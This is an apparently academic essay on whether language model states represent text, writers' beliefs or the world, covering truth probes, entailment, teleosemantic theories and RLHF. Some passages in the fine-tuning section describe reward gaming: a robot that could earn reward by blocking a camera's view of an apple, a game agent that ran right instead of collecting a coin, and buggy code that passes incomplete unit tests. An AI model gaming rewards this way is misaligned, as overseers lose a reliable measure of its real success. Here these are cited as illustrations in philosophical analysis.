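Since writers can be wrong, a predictor would benefit from marking which statements are true, even if it predicts that a particular writer will deny them. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for such a marker in the Llama-2 models, using simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. A single direction in the models' states largely separated the true statements from the false ones, and probes trained on one subject often worked on others. Pushing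 a state along this direction could make a model treat a false statement as true. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text were generally poor at detecting truth, so the direction didn't just measure how probable the words were.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann were more sceptical in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested two earlier kinds of truth probe and found that these could fail even on negations of their training sentences. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later explained much of this failure in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found one direction that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements, and another that tracks truth in affirmative statements but reverses in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions.

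A direction that generalises better could still represent what is commonly believed rather than what is true. The statement that Paris is in France, for example, is both true and commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their simple, uncontroversial examples couldn't distinguish the two. Researchers could do so by testing the direction on misconceptions that most writers share but a well-informed minority rejects.

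In a related test, Slocum and colleagues applied linear probes to their models trained on implanted facts. The states for many implanted falsehoods resembled those for genuine knowledge, though claims that contradicted basic science remained distinguishable. So the marker follows what a model has learned from text, even when the text is false. We would expect this if the marker meant "writers generally accept this". We would also expect it if the marker meant "this is true" and the model had picked up falsehoods from the documents, just as a person who read them might sincerely hold a false belief about cakes.

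A third possibility is that the direction tracks what the current writer or speaker would assert. The direction for "yes" reversed its effect after a long conversation about chakras, which suggests that what the characters in a text believe can override any fixed marker. An experiment to separate the three possibilities would need false but widely believed statements, in texts by a writer who rejects them for a different, equally false reason. Markers of truth, common opinion and the writer's view should then give different patterns across the statements.

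### What writers leave out

Writers also reveal something about meaning by what they leave out. Someone who has just written "Anna bought a poodle" won't usually add "Anna bought a dog", because the first sentence entails the second, which means the first can't be true unless the second is too. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved a theorem based on this observation. They assumed that writers say only what they believe and balance the information a sentence gives against the effort of writing it, and that the model predicts such writers perfectly.

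In simplified form, their test compares two choices. The first is whether a writer who has written x adds y or stops. The second is whether a writer who has written y repeats it or stops:

score = log [ P(x, y) / P(x, stop) ] − log [ P(y, y) / P(y, stop) ]

Repeating a sentence y takes effort and gives no new information. If x entails y, adding y after x is just as pointless, so the two terms are equal and the score is zero. Otherwise, adding y can be informative, and the score is higher. Someone with only the model's probabilities could therefore work out which sentences entail which, without knowing what any of them mean.

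This bears on whether model states are about text or about the world, because entailment concerns the situations that sentences describe. Every situation in which Anna buys a poodle, for example, is one in which she buys a dog. The theorem shows how writers' aims cause such relations to leave traces in text. Bender and Koller's octopus might therefore have learned something about poodles from what the islanders left out because they found it too obvious.

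Merrill and other colleagues tested the idea on real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). Their test detected entailment well above chance across many datasets and models, but in the opposite direction from the theory, with entailed sentences tending to score higher. The researchers concluded that real writers are more redundant than the theory assumes, for instance because they restate part of a point to explain it. The models' probabilities therefore reflect entailment as it appears in people's actual writing. However, a model could match these probabilities without having an internal state that represents any situation.

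### Whether a belief about Poland requires Poland

If models represent writers, they probably represent the world as well, because writers' beliefs are about the world. Even if a model needs only the writer's belief to predict a sentence about Poland's capital, it is hard to see how a state could represent the belief that Warsaw is the capital of Poland without representing Poland in some way.

For some purposes, a language model could represent what writers believe without representing what those beliefs are about. Andreas's network distinguished authors who believed A from those who believed B without needing to represent the subjects of those propositions. A language model could likewise have one state for writers who put "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is" and another for those who put "Kraków". These states would sort writers by their beliefs, but only as labels, much as a court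 clerk can record that a doctor suspects a subdural haematoma without knowing what one is.

Labels are not enough when a belief has consequences that were not in the model's training text. A writer who thinks the government has moved to Kraków will expect parliament to meet there, embassies to look for new buildings, and officials who live in Warsaw to face a long commute. To predict what this writer will say, a model has to combine the belief with information about governments, embassies and the distance between the cities. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* makes a related point in reply to the octopus argument, that a sufficiently capable reader could form hypotheses about who produced a text and what reality those people were responding to. There is little direct evidence so far that language models do this explicitly.

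Storing a complete description of Poland for every writer would also waste capacity. Suppose a model has to predict what a hundred writers will say about a thousand facts about the country, and each writer is wrong about ten of them. Separate lists would need 100,000 entries, while one shared list with a note of each writer's mistakes would need 2,000. Limited capacity is therefore a reason to expect a model to keep a common description of Poland and adjust it for the writer, as in the second mechanism Williams describes.

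A language model could use one shared description of Poland to predict a hundred people writing about it. That description could be of Poland itself or of what most people believe about it. If the capital moved and nobody heard, the description would still list Warsaw, and the writers would be as predictable as before. Modelling writers in detail gives a model a reason to have states that describe a country with a capital, a parliament and railways. This doesn't make the states about the real Poland, because a model would need the same kind of states to follow what people believe about a country in a novel.

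## Does pretraining give a state a function directed at text or at the world?

On a history-based theory, whether a model's description of Poland is about Poland depends on why training produced and kept it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies this test and argues that current language models face serious difficulties in meeting the theory's requirement of a suitable selection history, which is why it takes pretrained states to represent co-occurrence statistics. The simplest argument for a conclusion of this kind has three steps:

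1. A state is about whatever selection kept it for tracking.
2. Pretraining changes a model's weights only in response to the mismatch between the predicted token and the actual one.
3. Pretraining therefore selects states for tracking patterns of words, so those patterns are what the states are about.

Other philosophers have reasoned similarly. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports that Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that language models could produce meaningful text, because the prediction task is "intralinguistic", meaning it concerns only relations between words. Grindrod agrees that pretraining alone doesn't plausibly give a model functions that involve the world. The argument's second step is nearly right, but the first is controversial and the third doesn't follow from the other two.

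### Identical models with different histories

The first step implies that two models with the same weights could differ in what their states are about. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, considers this absurd. He imagines developers fine-tuning a model that is already so good at conversation that none of its weights change. If only fine-tuning can connect a model's words with the world, then the fine-tuned model refers to things and the original doesn't, although the two are identical. People then copy both files repeatedly, until there are thousands of identical models, only some of which refer to anything.

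Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar consequence. In their example of a "Swamp LLM", the random starting weights of an untrained model happen to match those of a trained one. The two models would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states would represent nothing, because nothing in its past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even brief training would begin to change this.

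This is odd but perhaps not absurd, since a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their histories. Copying a model raises no new problem, because the copy has its weights for the same reasons as the original. A better objection is that content is supposed to help explain what a system does, and if two models always behave alike, there is no difference in behavior for a difference in content to explain. Anyone who accepts this objection should reject the first step of the argument that the states are about text, and also every history-based argument that they are about the world.

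### Whether gradient descent selects anything

It isn't obvious that adjusting weights is a form of selection. Just before a network outputs its probabilities, it gives every token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. After each prediction, the training algorithm calculates an error for every token:

errorᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and yᵢ is 1 if that token came next and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that after "The capital of Poland is", a model gives "Warsaw" 60%, "Kraków" 30% and everything else 10%. If the text continues with "Warsaw", the errors (pᵢ − yᵢ) are −0.4 for "Warsaw" and +0.3 for "Kraków", so the update raises the score for "Warsaw" and lowers the score for "Kraków". If the writer mistakenly put "Kraków", the errors are +0.6 and −0.7, so the update lowers the score for the correct answer and raises the score for the wrong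 one.

The algorithm then works backwards through the network. For a small change in any number h in one of the model's states, it calculates

effect of h on the loss = Σᵢ errorᵢ × (effect of h on the score of token i)

and adjusts the weights so that h moves in the direction that lowers the loss. This supports the second step of the argument, because the calculation uses no information about Poland except what the text contains. But it also shows that the algorithm adjusts each part of the network according to what that part contributed to the error. Different parts can therefore come to do different jobs.

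Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that pretraining is similar enough to natural selection to give a model's states functions. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to stay, just as traits that increase fitness do. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that should lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this difference irrelevant because both processes optimise something and so provide a standard for telling normal from abnormal performance.

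Another difference is that organisms compete in evolution, while pretraining usually adjusts a single network without testing it against rivals. On a theory that requires competition between variants, pretraining would not give anything a function, whether directed at text or at the world. Shea's theory requires only that feedback stabilise an outcome. Pretraining does this, because later updates tend to undo any change that makes predictions worse.

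Even so, not everything in a trained network has a function. Some features survive from the random starting weights, and others are by-products of useful features, like the redness of blood. The starting weights also affect which mechanisms develop. In an example of Søgaard's, two models learn from the same data to predict "door" after "Benny slams the". One relies on the connection between slamming and doors, and the other on an accidental connection between Benny and doors. So to know a state's function, we need to know both what the loss rewarded and which mechanism training built in that model.

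The second step also leaves out the people who build models. Søgaard points out that "function" is ambiguous, since developers train a model to predict tokens but also keep it because of what it can do. If they keep a pretrained model because it answers factual questions well, then something other than next-token loss has helped select it. This exception is real but limited, because developers choose among finished models, and their choice does little to explain why a model has one particular state rather than another.

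### Why the toad's case is different

Worms affect a toad's brain only through images, so evolution might seem to have shaped the toad through a proximal signal, much as training shapes a model through text. If the toad's states can still be about worms, a model's states could likewise be about Poland.

The answer is that the worm affects the toad's success by a second route, which doesn't pass through the image. For a pretrained model, both routes pass through text:

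toad: worm → image → firing → snap, and worm → meal

model: fact → earlier words → state → prediction, and fact → next word → loss

A toad that snaps gets food only if there is a worm, even when the image is the same. By contrast, facts about Poland make no difference to a model's loss once the text is fixed. A model does just as well by correctly predicting a false sentence as a true one.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues for similar reasons that teleosemantics doesn't transfer to language models. The theory became credible as an account of animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, but it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems that training selects for producing adequate language.

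This is the best reason to think that pretraining directs functions at text, and the comparison with toads doesn't answer it. The comparison with brains that learn by prediction doesn't answer it either, because evolution kept those brains' learning mechanisms because they helped animals survive, and the only equivalent for pretraining is the developers' choices.

### Parts that serve prediction by tracking something else

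But the argument so far concerns what pretraining rewards in the model as a whole. Natural selection shapes toads only through how many offspring they leave, yet their T5(2) cells aren't about offspring. The cells help toads reproduce by responding to prey. Similarly, part of a language model might help predict text by tracking something other than text.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that language models are "only trained to predict the next word" by arguing that training for prediction could select for the ability to track features of the world. Some internal grasp of physics, for example, would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. They also argue that the objection would threaten human understanding, since human minds depend heavily on learning statistical patterns. This second reply is weaker because the dispute is about where a learner's feedback comes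 from, not whether it learns patterns.

Williams draws the same distinction between the task of a whole model and the functions of its parts. In his example, a writer who is bad at geography names the wrong city as a capital. The model succeeds if it predicts this mistake. One part of the model represents the capital as a step towards that prediction, and this part succeeds if it represents the correct city.

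In an example that Goldstein and Levinstein take from Dennis Stampe, a drop in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also causes a storm, so the reading can represent the storm although neither causes the other. A model's state is in a similar position, because the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital helps cause both the earlier words and the next one. Now suppose a family keeps a barometer only because it predicts storms. The mechanism inside still has the job of responding to air pressure, since that is how the barometer predicts storms. So the fact that something persists because it predicts X doesn't imply that all its parts are about X.

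The analogy has limits because a language model's states, unlike a barometer, were not designed to respond to a particular thing in the world. We therefore have to find out whether they respond to facts and whether that is why they lower the loss.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token the model's proximate function, and argue that some states may also have an "ultimate" function that involves the world. On this view, sensitivity to patterns in text can be a means of tracking the world. Williams instead treats tracking the world as a means of predicting text, and this seems to fit pretraining better. Training keeps a state that tracks the world only if this improves prediction, and would replace it with one that tracked the world less accurately if that lowered the loss.

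Pretraining may give a state the function of tracking what people believe about the world rather than the world itself. Suppose that 1,000 training sentences depend on a state that could track either Poland's actual capital or what people generally believe the capital to be. The two are the same in 990 of the sentences, but the other ten were written just after the capital moved, when hardly anyone knew. Both kinds of state help equally in predicting the 990. In the other ten, a state that tracks common belief helps, while one that tracks the actual capital makes prediction worse unless a later stage corrects for it.

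A fact that nobody knows can help a model predict text only if it affects the text in some other way, as the temperature does when an automatic weather station writes the log. For most subjects, then, pretraining can give a part of the model the function of tracking something beyond words, but it offers little reason to say that the part tracks the world rather than what well-informed people believe about it.

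### The tentative case for games and other rule-bound domains

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. First, the state must carry information about that thing because of a causal connection, however indirect, and the system must use this information. Second, selection or learning must have kept the state because it carries that information. They argue that text-trained models can meet the first condition because the world shapes what people write. The second is harder to meet because learning must have kept the state for its information about the world, and not only for its information about words.

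They argue that pretraining can sometimes meet this requirement. People can describe any situation in many ways. A model could memorise each description separately, or it could represent the situation and work out how people would describe it. The second strategy takes less capacity, just as storing one shared description of Poland does when a model has to predict many writers. Training should therefore favour this strategy, which produces states that track the hidden causes of the text.

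This explains why training would favour hidden variables over memorised sentences, but the variables needn't be facts about the situations described. They could equally be genres, writers' nationalities or general patterns in word use. Grindrod makes a related point by imagining a language that has a sophisticated structure but whose words refer to nothing. A model could learn to predict this language very well, presumably by finding efficient hidden variables, but those variables would not track anything outside the language.

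Grindrod's example shows that next-token training doesn't guarantee functions that involve the world, but it leaves open whether training on English can produce them. That depends on where the patterns in the training data came from. If toads had evolved among images of worms without any actual worms, their T5(2) cells wouldn't represent worms, but we can infer little from that about real toads.

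In a more extreme version of Grindrod's case, a random process produces a corpus identical to a real one, letter for letter. Two models with the same starting weights, one trained on each corpus, would undergo the same updates. If a state's history includes only the tokens and the updates, the two models' states must have the same functions, but if it also includes what produced the tokens, only the model trained on the real corpus can have states about Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition supports the view that only that model can, because random text carries no information about Poland. Their opponents can reply that this information made no difference to the training, since the updates were the same without it.

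Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim mainly to domains such as board games, which have a fixed set of pieces and exact rules. Their main example is Othello-GPT. They argue that its internal representation of the board persisted because it helped predict legal moves, and that it is accurate only if it matches the state of the game. This is a better case than most because interventions on the network's states show that it uses this representation. But exact rules also make a game more like a text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello are "essentially a kind of language" that makes some moves grammatical and others not. Othello-GPT's transcripts couldn't misreport a game, so its training is evidence that a state can come to track a hidden structure, but not that it can track the world where the world and the text differ.

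Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes. Even when all the examples were reds, GPT-3 could use them to work out codes for blues. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such examples set a standard of success that depends on the colours, and that the model then selects internal states that meet it, without any change to its weights. However, the colour codes are themselves text, and this account uses "selection" very loosely. The examples can guide which states the model enters, but the model receives no feedback on its answer, and nothing lasts beyond the prompt.

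### Applying the five solutions to a pretrained model

The solutions to the distality problem have different requirements, so they lead to different conclusions about pretraining. The table applies them to a state that helps a model predict sentences about Poland's capital, assuming the model uses the same state for many such sentences.

| Solution | Does the pretrained model meet the demand? | What the state is about |
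|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Largely. Many wordings lead to the same state, and training adds new ones | The capital or what people generally say about it, but no particular words |
| Millikan | Not for the actual world. Later layers succeed when they predict the writer correctly | What the writer takes the capital to be |
| Neander | Only if the model responds to words as a means of responding to the situation | Undecided without evidence about the mechanism |
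| Schulte | Partly. Some states stay the same across languages that varied in training | Probably the shared belief, unless the fact is a more natural candidate |
| Shea | No. All feedback comes from text | Patterns of text, unless tracking the facts is a separate step in prediction |

Dretske's solution most strongly supports the view that the model's states are about the world. "Warsaw", "Varsovie" and "the city where the Sejm meets" can all lead to the same state, and no fixed list of phrases covers everything the model might learn to connect with it. But the phrases have both the city and a body of common belief about it in common, and Dretske's requirement doesn't determine which of the two the state is about. Also, once the weights are fixed, the model can connect new phrases with the state only for the length of a prompt.

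On Millikan's theory, the state's consumers are the later layers, which use it to produce the next-token probabilities. A state in the last layer that only raises the probability of "Warsaw" means roughly that "Warsaw" comes next. But when the model uses a state in many contexts, the right next word might be "Warsaw" in one sentence, "parliament" in another and "there" in a third. No single word explains the successful predictions in all three, but in each the writer took Warsaw to be the capital of Poland. If the writer was wrong, the later layers still succeeded by following the writer, so their success depends on the writer's view of Poland, not on the truth about it.

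On Neander's theory, the answer depends on why the model responds to the wording of its prompt. It might do so as a means of responding to the situation the prompt describes, or only as a means of predicting more words. Training could produce either mechanism, and only experiments on the model can show which one it has.

Schulte's solution rules out particular wordings as what a state represents if the state stays the same across them. Among equally natural causes, it favours the closest, and the writers' shared belief is closer than the fact. Someone could object that a single fact about a city is more natural than similar beliefs held by millions of people. The answer then depends on which is more natural, and Schulte's definition of natural as "least disjunctive" doesn't clearly settle that.

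On Shea's theory, matching the facts helps a model only because the facts correlate with the text, which is the reverse of the order of explanation for the toad. This favours the view that the content is about text, at least for the model as a whole. Williams's distinction allows a part of the model to have a different function, if experiments show that the model tracks capitals as a separate step.

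None of the five verdicts establishes that the state is about the actual capital rather than what writers say or believe about it. Most also don't support the view that the state is about simple word frequencies. What a writer takes to be true is a stranger content than either, and it may not match any ordinary human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since suggested that language models may have partly "alien" contents, because training selects their states under pressures unlike those that shaped animals. A model might divide up its subject matter in whatever way helps prediction, even though people wrote all the text.

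### Reference, appropriate texts and public language

Some philosophers look for a connection between language models and the world that doesn't depend on what training selected each state to do. Søgaard argues that all language models, fine-tuned or not, can refer to the world, and that two sources contribute to this. He favours the structure of a model's states as the source for colour words, since it may match the structure of colours closely enough to fix what those words refer to, and the chain of communication connecting a name with its bearer as the source for proper names.

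Søgaard accepts that a model's function is, in a sense, to predict the next word, but replies that the structure of its states serves this function directly. He cites studies in which models performed better on various tasks when their states were more similar in structure to those of models in other languages or to databases of facts. He takes this to satisfy Shea's requirement that a match with the world should explain success directly, not through some other match. But someone who argues for text would deny that the requirement is met, because the match with the world may help only through a match with what people write. Søgaard also distinguishes reference to the world itself from reference to some representation of the world, such as a set of images. He argues that the evidence supports at least the second, weaker kind.

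In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant considers what a model as a whole represents to its users, as a map represents a city. He compares three answers from the philosophy of science. A model might represent whatever it resembles, whatever its users intend it to represent, or whatever the accepted norms for its use make it represent. The last view explains why a map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon when someone tries to navigate Brussels with it.

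Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" texts that its makers construct. They remove duplicate paragraphs, exclude pages that contain blacklisted words, and filter out writing that isn't similar enough to trusted sources such as Wikipedia, so even a pretrained model doesn't simply capture how people write. Fine-tuning adds further preferences. But a map can represent Lisbon to its readers without having any states that guide what the map itself does, so Ruyant's conclusion doesn't settle what a model's internal states are about.

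Philosophers of mind have theories of what makes a mental state meaningful, and philosophers of language have separate theories for utterances. Grindrod argues that the theories for utterances suit language models better, because we want to know whether the models use words as ordinary speakers do or only produce the right shapes. An ant that happened to trace a sentence in the sand would have produced the right shapes without saying anything.

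One of the theories Grindrod applies comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished two kinds of name users. Producers have dealings with the thing named and can add to the shared information about it. Consumers (in a different sense from Millikan's) rely on that information, as everyone now does with the name "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks language models qualify as consumers because they have stored much of the information associated with each name. In his view, they use "Warsaw" to refer to Warsaw, but they depend on people who have been there or have other direct connections with it. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, but Grindrod drops this condition.

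Grindrod also applies Millikan's account of language, which holds that a word survives in a community because using it benefits both speakers and hearers. A new use of the word is meaningful if this benefit helps explain why someone or something produced it. The ant's sentence fails this test, and Grindrod thinks a program that chooses each word based only on the previous one would probably fail too. He thinks a language model passes because pretraining has made it sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word in the past. He acknowledges that this explanation is very different from the one for a human speaker.

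Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the meaning of a model's words as depending on the content of its states. But if Grindrod is right, a model's sentence that Warsaw is the capital of Poland can be about the city, and false if the capital has moved, even if the states that produced it were only about text. The meaning of a model's sentences would then not be evidence of what its states are about.

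## Does later fine-tuning change what the states are about?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what the writer wrote, even when it is false. Later training can instead reward outputs based on something other than the original text, such as a person's judgement, the result of running a program or the position of an object in a room. On a history-based theory of content, this new feedback can give the model's states new functions, and so new content. How much the content changes depends on what the feedback responds to.

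### What each kind of fine-tuning rewards

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. They may choose the examples for their accuracy, but the loss still measures only how well the model predicts the next token, so a false example answer trains the model as effectively as a true one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements instead. In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how developers collect prompts, including factual questions with one true answer, and have the model answer each of them several times. Human raters rank the answers by norms such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores. The route from a fact to the model's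 weights is:

fact → rater's belief → ranking → reward model's score → weights

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the standard formulas. The reward model r learns by minimising

loss = −E[ ln σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ]

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the rater preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and E is the average over all comparisons. The function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. A difference of 3, for example, means about 95%. The language model then changes so as to maximise

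E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( new model ‖ old model )

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the probabilities it had before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often grade the model's output. It compares the model's final answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code on unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. The reward then depends on what the code does, without anyone having to form a belief about it. But people usually write the tests and may leave something out. A sorting program that wrongly deletes duplicates will pass if none of the test lists contains any.

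Rewards for actions can depend on objects. In an experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, an agent explored a simulated room and was told the name of each object it looked at, as in "This is a dax". The objects then changed places, and the agent got a reward if it followed an instruction such as "pick up a dax". The reward did not depend on a rater's opinion. A real robot's reward depends on whatever measures success. If a camera is used to check whether the robot has grasped an apple, the robot might earn the same reward by holding its hand between the camera and the apple.

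Even when a reward depends on something in the world, the trained system may not track that thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right instead, which worked in training because the coin was always at that end of the level.

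### Accuracy or the raters' beliefs

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce outputs "labelled as true", according to Grindrod's summary of the case for it. Philosophers disagree over whether this gives the model's states the function of matching what is true or of matching what people label as true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning can make a model's states about the world. When raters reward factual accuracy, the model's success depends on the facts, so a fine-tuned model that says something false has failed at one of its functions and misrepresented the world. This holds even if the model is unreliable. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a missed predator, but their states are still about predators.

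Williams reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the two stages of training. Unlike next-token loss, raters can mark an answer down because it is false, so its falsity helps explain why fine-tuning made the model less likely to give it. This argument is about the whole model's task. Williams takes it as a further reason to expect internal structures whose function is to match the world, not as proof that a particular state has that function.

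*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* instead concludes that fine-tuning causes a model's states to be about human beliefs, which reach the model through text and annotations of its outputs. Arai and Tsugawa come to a similar conclusion from a very different starting point. They favour a theory on which words get their meaning from norms about what follows from what, rather than from representing things. They propose that truth for a language model is a matter of consensus, which human feedback helps to establish.

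Cojocariu objects that a fine-tuned model's connection to the world comes only from the raters. A frog bears the consequences of its own mistakes. In human feedback, however, a rater judges text using beliefs from her own life, and the model receives only a number. Training therefore selects for text that satisfies people who have contact with the world, without giving the model that contact.

Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who brought a language model from Earth. Their use of "outside", "heavy" and "storm" soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal vacuum and storms consist of dust. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. It changes only when the settlers' own writing enters its training data.

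The Mars case shows that a trained model can be badly out of date, but not that its states were never about anything in the world. An old map of a city is still about the city, and a frog's states can still be about things in the world even if it is moved to an unfamiliar habitat, where it may snap at the wrong things for the rest of its life. The point about borrowing is stronger, but feedback from someone else can produce content about the world. A handler who knows where the drugs are can train a dog to find them by rewarding it with a toy. The drugs do nothing for the dog, but its state when it smells them is still plausibly about the drugs, or at least about their smell. However, the dog can smell the drugs, whereas a model that receives only text relies on other people for its evidence as well as its rewards.

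### A false belief that every rater shares

The views come apart when the raters are wrong. Suppose that all of them believe Sydney is the capital of Australia. Before human feedback, the model answers "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time. The raters prefer "Sydney" in 95% of comparisons, with the rest down to style or carelessness, so the reward model scores it about 3 points higher. The formula for the second stage has a known solution:

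new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

When β is 1, training multiplies the odds of "Sydney" by e³, or about 20, which lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 80% to about 17%.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the fine-tuned model now misrepresents Australia, much as an animal misrepresents its surroundings when it gives a false alarm. This fits the ordinary judgement that "Sydney" is a wrong answer. But the comparison is imperfect, because selection keeps an animal's alarm for the times when there is a real predator, and false alarms bring no benefit. Fine-tuning fully rewarded the answer "Sydney" every time, even though it was never true.

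The problem remains even if the function belongs, as seems reasonable, to a more general mechanism for answering geography questions, which training kept because most of the answers that raters approved were true. A mechanism that followed the raters' beliefs would earn the reward on every question, including the ones about Australia. Williams argues that frogs snap at flies, and not merely at small black things, because flies kept the behaviour going. By the same test, the raters' approval kept the model's answers going, and the raters approved of what they believed.

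This favours *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, but the same reasoning also applies beyond the raters' beliefs. Suppose the raters know that Canberra is Australia's capital, but the reward model has learned to favour confident answers because the raters like them. It scores "Sydney, of course" above "I think it's Canberra", and training reinforces the higher-scoring answer. If a function must be directed at whatever the reward always tracked, it is directed at the reward model's output and not at anyone's beliefs. This is the distality problem again, and someone who stops at the raters' beliefs needs a reason for stopping there, just as someone who stops at the worm does.

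The result also depends on how people rate the answers. If they look up each answer in an atlas, they will discover their mistake, and the reward will depend on the atlas and not only on their existing beliefs. Rating from existing beliefs and rating with an atlas are both called "human feedback", although they give a model's states quite different histories.

Shared mistakes affect other kinds of reward less, and sometimes not at all. A robot rewarded for lifting an apple gets the same reward whatever people believe about the apple's weight. If a computer checks an answer by multiplying two numbers, a widespread error about multiplication can't change the reward. Unit tests are partly affected. If every programmer thought that all years divisible by four were leap years, they would write tests that reward a calendar program for treating 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't, but their mistake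 wouldn't affect whether the program crashed.

### States that fine-tuning merely keeps

Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, and it probably leaves many of a model's states nearly unchanged. The states for Australia, for example, might have formed in pretraining because they helped predict text. It isn't obvious that they acquire a new function just because they remain after fine-tuning.

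In 1994, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a "modern history" theory of functions, which says that a trait's function depends on why selection has kept it recently, not on why it first arose. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm, but if selection now keeps them in birds because they help with flight, they have the function of helping with flight. On this theory, a trait can also lose its function when selection stops maintaining it. If the theory applies to language models, a state that began as a tool for predicting text could become a state for answering correctly.

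Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to rely on something like this when they argue, in a later summary, that states which help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that matters for success. But a state can also persist simply because training hasn't changed it. Mutations constantly damage an organism's genes, so a complicated trait that has lasted a long time has usually needed selection to maintain it, whereas a network's weights generally stay the same until an update changes them. If the reward never depends on information about Australia, the model's states for Australia can survive fine-tuning anyway. Many developers also fine-tune by freezing the original weights and adding a small set of new ones, which preserves much of the old network whether or not it is useful.

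The penalty for moving away from the old model is another reason. In the Canberra example, raising β from 1 to 5 reduces the factor of 20 to about 1.8, and the model still answers "Canberra" 69% of the time. The state behind that answer has survived, even though the raters punished it, because it helps reproduce the old model's output. So on the modern history theory, fine-tuning hasn't given the state the function of satisfying the raters or of being accurate, even though "Canberra" is accurate.

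Researchers could test whether fine-tuning actively maintains a state by damaging the state partway through. If the reward fell and later updates restored the state, the reward was helping to keep it. If neither happened, the state was probably left over from pretraining. The second result would be unsurprising if fine-tuning mostly selects a persona and leaves the model's information about the world alone.

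### When answers change but the information stays

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether post-training changes what models represent or how they turn those representations into answers. He compared six pretrained models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

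For each text, Laubrock measured how much more probable a model made the answer "AI" than "human". He summarised the results as d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology. A d′ of 0 means the model does no better than chance at scoring AI texts higher than human ones. A d′ of 1 means it scores the AI text higher in about 76% of pairs of one AI and one human text, and a negative d′ means it tends to get the order backwards. A general preference for one answer doesn't change d′, because it affects all texts alike.

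Probes could distinguish the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspapers and 3.70 for textbooks. The models' answers mostly didn't distinguish them, and post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same prompt, the answers' d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34. For example, Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries, equivalent to going from about 88% of pairs in the right order to 68%. But d′ fell with all three of Laubrock's prompts in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

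The other main task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Post-training had the opposite effect on this task. The table shows d′ for the probes and the answers, with a maximum of 4.54.

| Model | Probe, before post-training | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
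| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The figures for the two Gemma models before post-training are less reliable, because the models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on "True" and "False". Still, every model contained the information before post-training, but several didn't use it properly.

Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", then applied it to negated ones. In the pretrained OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. It seems to have picked up whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe tended to rank the true statements higher, with a d′ of 0.69 and 3.05. The direction had therefore come to track,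 at least to some extent, whether the whole statement was true. Laubrock didn't check whether the models' answers followed this direction statement by statement.

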